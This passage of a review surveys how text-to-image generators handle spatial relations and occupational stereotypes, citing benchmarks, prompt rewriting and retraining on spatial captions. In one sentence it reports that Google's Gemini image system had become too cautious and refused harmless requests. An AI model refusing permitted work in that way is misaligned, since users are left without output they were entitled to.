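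*SANEval* (2026) also tests simple prompts but reports lower spatial scores, 0.44 for GPT Image 1 and 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Its prompts also cover nearness, which is harder to define than left and right. Changing the language model in its scoring system lowered GPT Image 1's score by a further 0.1, so some of the shortfall may come from the measurement. GPT Image 1 has scored 44%, 75% and 88% on three tests of basic placement, so a score for its spatial ability means little without the name of the test.

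### Whose left?

Gu and colleagues wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts. Each pair describes the same layout twice, once from the viewer's perspective and once from the perspective of an object in the scene. For example, when a man faces the viewer, his left hand is on the right side of the picture. All 22 generators did worse with prompts written from the object's perspective, and even the strongest still fail on them, as the second column of the table shows.

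Errors are concentrated in cases where the object's point of view conflicts with the viewer's. When an object's left was also the picture's left, accuracy averaged 61%, close to the 66% for prompts written from the viewer's point of view. When the two were reversed, accuracy fell to 19%, although the same layouts reached 69% when the prompt described them from the viewer's point of view. In 74% of the reversed cases where the software could locate the objects, the generator had placed the target according to the viewer's left and right instead of the object's. The failures are systematic, since one can predict both which prompts will fail and what the wrong picture will look like.

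Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GenSpace*, also list switching between a viewer's and an object's perspective among the main weaknesses of current generators, along with following stated measurements such as distances.

### Crowded scenes

In *Everything in Its Place*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test called SpatialGenEval from 1,230 long prompts of about 60 words each. Each prompt combines ten requirements, including position, facing direction, relative size and which object partly hides another. A vision-language model, which can process both images and text, then answers ten multiple-choice questions about each image without seeing the prompt.

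The best of 23 generators, Seedream 4.0, scored 62.7%, where guessing gives about 20%. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the version Gokhale and colleagues tested, scored 28.5%. On the questions about position, Seedream 4.0 scored 57.2%, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 did no better than guessing. Even Seedream scored only 32.1% on comparisons of size or quantity and 33.8% on partly hidden objects.

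The judge's errors may explain some of that. On 200 images that people also examined, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type of answer) was 87% for questions about objects and their attributes, but only 73% for the group that includes comparison and hidden objects. An answer also counted only if the judge gave it in at least four of five attempts, so inconsistent answers from the judge would lower the scores.

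Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 image generators in *Easier Painting than Thinking* and also found that the generators struggle with dense scenes. They did even worse when a prompt only implied what the picture should contain.

A generator can score low on long prompts without being bad at any one thing. Kamath and colleagues' harder successor to GenEval used prompts with three to ten elements, each an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. The best generators got about 85% of the elements right, but no generator got more than 35.8% of whole prompts right. Most of the difference arises because every element in a prompt has to be right. If each element had an independent 85% chance of success, about 38% of the prompts would be entirely correct. But spatial relations were among the hardest elements, along with counting and verbs such as "chasing".

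## Do better prompts or better training data correct these failures?

Adding a word such as "female" to a prompt usually changes who appears in the picture, but it can fail when the request goes against a strong stereotype. Rewording a spatial prompt barely changes where the objects go. Retraining generators on captions that describe positions worked better than rewording, but the retrained generators still misplaced many objects.

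### Adding the missing descriptor

Naik and Nushi tested expanded prompts for occupations, such as "a male nurse" or "a junior biologist". They generated 250 images per prompt and labelled them with the FairFace classifier. Most images showed the kind of person requested. But about 5% of DALL-E 2's images for prompts such as "male childcare worker" and "female security guard" showed the other gender, and at least 9% of its images for "black mail carrier" showed white people.

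Stable Diffusion ignored the added words more often. It drew women in 60% of the images for "a male administrative assistant", 53% for "a male receptionist" and 25% for "a male housekeeper". It drew men in 24% of the images for "a female police officer" and 19% for "a female roofer".

FairFace's mistakes could account for some of the small percentages, but not for 60%. The results for race are less certain. FairFace labelled 17% of the people in Stable Diffusion's images of "a Middle Eastern special ed teacher" as white and 21% as Indian. It may have mislabelled them, and the neutral prompts had produced too few Middle Eastern or Indian people to check its accuracy on those groups.

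Expanded prompts can also have side effects. DALL-E 2's neutral prompt for an announcer produced mostly men. Adding "female" produced women, but most looked East Asian, and the pictures were less varied. Naik and Nushi compared the images with photographs from an image search using FID, where a lower score means the two sets are more alike. The neutral prompt scored 201, the female prompt 237 and the male prompt 164. Across occupations, DALL-E 2's images were usually closer to the photographs when the prompt named the gender that already dominated its pictures of the job, such as men for roofers and women for nurses.

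These FID values are weak evidence of lower quality. FID normally represents each image with 2,048 numbers, and estimating their covariance well takes thousands of images. With a few hundred, the distance tends to come out too high. The real photographs also differed by prompt, because they came from separate searches for "female announcer" and "male announcer". Different search results could therefore change a score even if the generated pictures stayed the same.

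FID also combines realism and variety in a single score. Naik and Nushi suspect that a lack of variety caused much of the difference. If so, the score of 237 mainly reflects how similar the women looked. Asking people to rate individual images would separate realism from variety.

### When companies rewrite prompts

A company can expand prompts automatically without telling the user. In its 2023 post, Microsoft argued that users should be able to see and control this expansion because of the loss of diversity and quality. Two well-known cases partly support that position.

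In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 for prompts that described a person without giving race or gender. It reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't explain the method, but users soon worked out that the system was adding words to their prompts. When they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying the text, some signs read "black" or "female". The change probably did diversify the images, but users had to test the system with prompts like these to learn what it had added.

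In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew people of several races as German soldiers of 1943, and Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

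If Gemini had shown users the expanded prompt, they could have deleted the unwanted words. That would have helped with the pictures of soldiers, but only after a bad first picture, and it wouldn't have helped with the refusals. The system also needs to follow explicit requests and recognise when a prompt already implies who should appear.

### What should the default be?

Automatic expansion needs a target, and people disagree about what it should be. One option is to match actual shares, so that a large collection of pictures gives an accurate impression of the workforce. But about 4% of US construction labourers are women, so someone who generates four pictures of a construction labourer would see at least one woman only about 15% of the time. Actual shares also vary by country and year, and may themselves be unjust.

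Showing women and men equally often would weaken the link between a job and a gender, and a set of four pictures would include a woman about 94% of the time. But equal shares would misrepresent many occupations, and for race the result depends on the choice of categories. With six equally common groups, for example, Asian people would make up about 17% of the people shown. Splitting "Asian" into East Asian and Southeast Asian would raise that to about 29%.

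The disagreement depends partly on what a picture is for. If a picture of "a doctor" is a claim about doctors in general, accuracy matters most. If it is one acceptable example, a female doctor is as correct as a male one, and the case for showing men and women equally often depends on how thousands of such pictures affect the people who see them. In a historical prompt, though, the setting limits who could plausibly appear.

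A third option is to let the user decide. This avoids imposing one answer on everyone, but many users will not specify anything, so the developer still has to choose a default. It also works only if the generator does what the user asks.

In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how image generators respond to prompts that state or contradict a stereotype. They wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one neutral, one naming a stereotypical attribute, and one naming its opposite. The stereotypes came from two human-written collections. The open generator Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation".

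Overall, Qwen-Image fulfilled 72% of the stereotypical requests and 48% of the opposite ones. In scenes where all three of its neutral images had shown the stereotype, it fulfilled 97% and 54%. The 97% is unsurprising, since the stereotype appeared in those scenes even when nobody asked for it. Opposite requests succeeded about as often in scenes with a weaker default (53%), so the gap widened because the model fulfilled more of the stereotypical requests. But where the default was strongest, 31% of the images for opposite requests showed the stereotype the user had tried to avoid, compared with 2.8% in scenes without a default.

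These rates don't apply to ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. About a third of the original scenes did. The gap appeared again in new images and in Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used in the selection. Dai and colleagues did not test the explicit requests on the leading commercial generators, which may follow them better.

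### Correcting the default automatically

Dai and colleagues also tried to reduce the stereotypes in images from neutral prompts. One method uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, and another shifts the numerical version of the prompt away from the stereotype. When the researchers specified which stereotype the scene evoked, a combined score for bias and fit to the prompt rose by up to 9.5 points, compared with at most 2.9 points when the software had to look up a likely stereotype itself. A company that corrects prompts automatically would also have to work without being given the stereotype, because it has to guess what might go wrong with each prompt.

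*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) also changes the prompt's numerical version, without retraining the generator. It was tested on the generator FLUX, with 100 images per profession before and after the change. The unmodified generator showed severe gender skews for jobs such as carpenter and judge. All the correction methods tested generally increased diversity, and one version of the new method also increased racial diversity while keeping the pictures close to the original subject. The tests measured diversity by entropy, which is highest when all groups are equally common. Equal shares are therefore the goal, and a generator that matched the real workforce would score badly for most jobs.

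*DebFilter* (2026) lets the user choose whether to correct gender, age or both. The choice matters because correcting one bias can leave another unchanged. *BiasIG* (2026), which compares eight generators and three correction methods, reports that newer generators are fairly balanced by sex but still lack racial diversity.

### Rewording and steering the layout

In the spatial study, Gokhale and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rephrase each of 500 prompts in three ways. For example, "An apple below a skateboard" became "beneath the skateboard lies an apple". With Stable Diffusion 2.1, VISOR (the share of images with both objects in the right arrangement) was 30.5% for the original prompts and 30.0% for the rephrased ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

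Splitting the prompt into two sentences, such as "There is a cat to the left. There is a dog to the right", had mixed results. In Stable Diffusion v1, conditional VISOR rose from 63.0% to 65.8%, but both objects appeared together less often. Object accuracy fell from 29.9% to 25.0%, which lowered VISOR from 18.8% to 16.4%.

More precise wording might help with ambiguous words. Given the prompt "a skateboard below a mouse", some generators drew the animal and others the computer accessory. A user can write "computer mouse", though Gokhale and colleagues did not test this.

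Attend-and-Excite changes the generation process instead of the prompt's wording. As a diffusion model removes noise, it links each word of the prompt to regions of the picture. If no region is strongly linked to "cat", the cat tends to go missing. The user marks the object words, and the method adjusts the unfinished picture to strengthen their links. Compared with Stable Diffusion v1, it raised object accuracy from 29.9% to 42.1%, but conditional VISOR fell slightly, from 63.0% to 61.2%. Fewer objects were missing, but their arrangement did not improve. Overall VISOR still rose from 18.8% to 25.8%, which could be mistaken for spatial progress if read alone.

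(Attend-and-Excite's published figures are not fully consistent. Its four VISOR-n scores average 18.3%, although they should average 25.8%. They would fit if most prompts had only about three images instead of four.)

### Do the training captions explain the errors?

A generator can't easily learn "left of" if captions rarely contain it. In *What’s “up” with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) found that common spatial prepositions appeared in under 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, the part of LAION with about two billion image-caption pairs. Their count excluded nonspatial phrases such as "under $25".

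That is still about four million captions, so rarity can't fully explain the failures. Many of those captions are also poor training examples, since "left" may mean the viewer's left or the subject's, and some captions only transcribe text printed on the picture. Kamath and colleagues retrained CLIP on four million captions with spatial prepositions, but its accuracy at matching photographs to the right preposition rose only from 31.0% to 33.1% (guessing gives 25%). CLIP doesn't generate images, but Stable Diffusion v1 uses its text component to interpret prompts.

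Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues suggest another cause in *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024). Training software often mirrors pictures at random but leaves the captions unchanged, so a cat described as "to the left of a dog" is on the right half the time. If this had happened throughout Stable Diffusion's training, its conditional VISOR for left and right should be about 50%. But Gokhale and colleagues measured 64% for "left" and 63% for "right", no worse than for "above" and "below". Mirroring may have made left and right harder to learn, but it can't have kept the model from learning them at all.

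### Retraining on spatial captions

In its post, Microsoft suggested generating new captions that state where things are. Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Getting it Right*. Three of Nushi's VISOR co-authors were on the team, though she was not. They had a vision-language model describe the spatial relations in about six million images and called the result SPRIGHT. The word "left" appeared in 0.3% of the LAION captions they sampled and in 24% of the new ones. People judged only about two thirds of the sampled sentences from the new captions correct.

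They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 13,500 of these images, using the ordinary caption half the time and the spatial one otherwise. VISOR rose from 30.3% to 36.0%. In a second experiment, training on only 444 images, each with more than 18 objects, raised VISOR to 43.2%. The share of prompts with all four generated images correct rose from 4.7% to 16.2%.

The effect of training depended heavily on the choice of images. On a separate spatial test, the original generator scored 0.151. Training on 444 images with fewer than six objects lowered the score to 0.131, while 444 images with more than 18 objects raised it to 0.213, so adding spatial words to captions is not enough by itself. A generator trained only on spatial captions tended to leave out objects, so it did worse than one trained on an even mix of spatial and other captions.

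Salaberria and colleagues made their captions from the boxes people had drawn around objects in MS-COCO photographs. A simple rule compares two boxes and fills in a sentence such as "a cat to the left of a dog". When the software mirrors a picture, it also mirrors the boxes, so the caption stays true. Their dataset, SR4G, covers 14 relations and can produce 9.9 million image-caption pairs from about 103,000 photographs.

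To check whether the generator had learned the relations or just memorised particular pairs, they also trained it on 45 kinds of object and tested it on 30 others. The gain in conditional VISOR was almost the same.

| Change to Stable Diffusion | Object accuracy | Conditional VISOR | VISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRIGHT, 13,500 images | 47.8% → 53.6% | 63.2% → 67.2% | 30.3% → 36.0% |
| SPRIGHT, 444 images with many objects | 47.8% → 60.7% | 63.2% → 71.2% | 30.3% → 43.2% |
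| SR4G, all kinds of object | 42.8% → 45.6% | 64.0% → 69.5% | 27.4% → 31.7% |
| SR4G, tested on new kinds of object | 44.4% → 42.4% | 64.0% → 69.4% | 28.4% → 29.4% |

All four rows start from version 2.1, but the SR4G scores cover 14 relations and the SPRIGHT scores only four, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

Retraining improved the arrangement of objects, which Attend-and-Excite did not. But about two thirds of the proportional gain in VISOR from SPRIGHT came from drawing both objects more often. SR4G failed for some relations, such as "inside", where conditional VISOR fell from 50.8% to 43.4%.

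Wang and colleagues, who built the SpatialGenEval test of long prompts, made a training set by giving 1,100 new prompts to 14 generators, which produced 15,400 images. A language model then edited each prompt to match its image, so that the text gave the actual position of any misplaced object. Training on the images and edited prompts raised the SpatialGenEval score of Stable Diffusion XL from 41.2% to 45.4%, UniWorld-V1 from 54.2% to 59.9% and OmniGen2 from 56.4% to 60.8%. Scores for position alone rose by 6 to 8 points.

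It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the spatial descriptions. Many of the training pictures came from stronger generators than the models being trained, and the training prompts were constructed the same way as the test prompts. Repeating the training with the same pictures and plain captions would help separate these causes. Wang and colleagues report that scores kept rising as they added data, but they added the pictures from the best generators last, so the later gains may reflect better pictures as well as more data.

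They suggest that the component that interprets the prompt matters too. In their tests, generators that use a large language model for this usually beat those that rely on CLIP alone. But these newer generators also tend to be larger, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from interpreting the prompt better.
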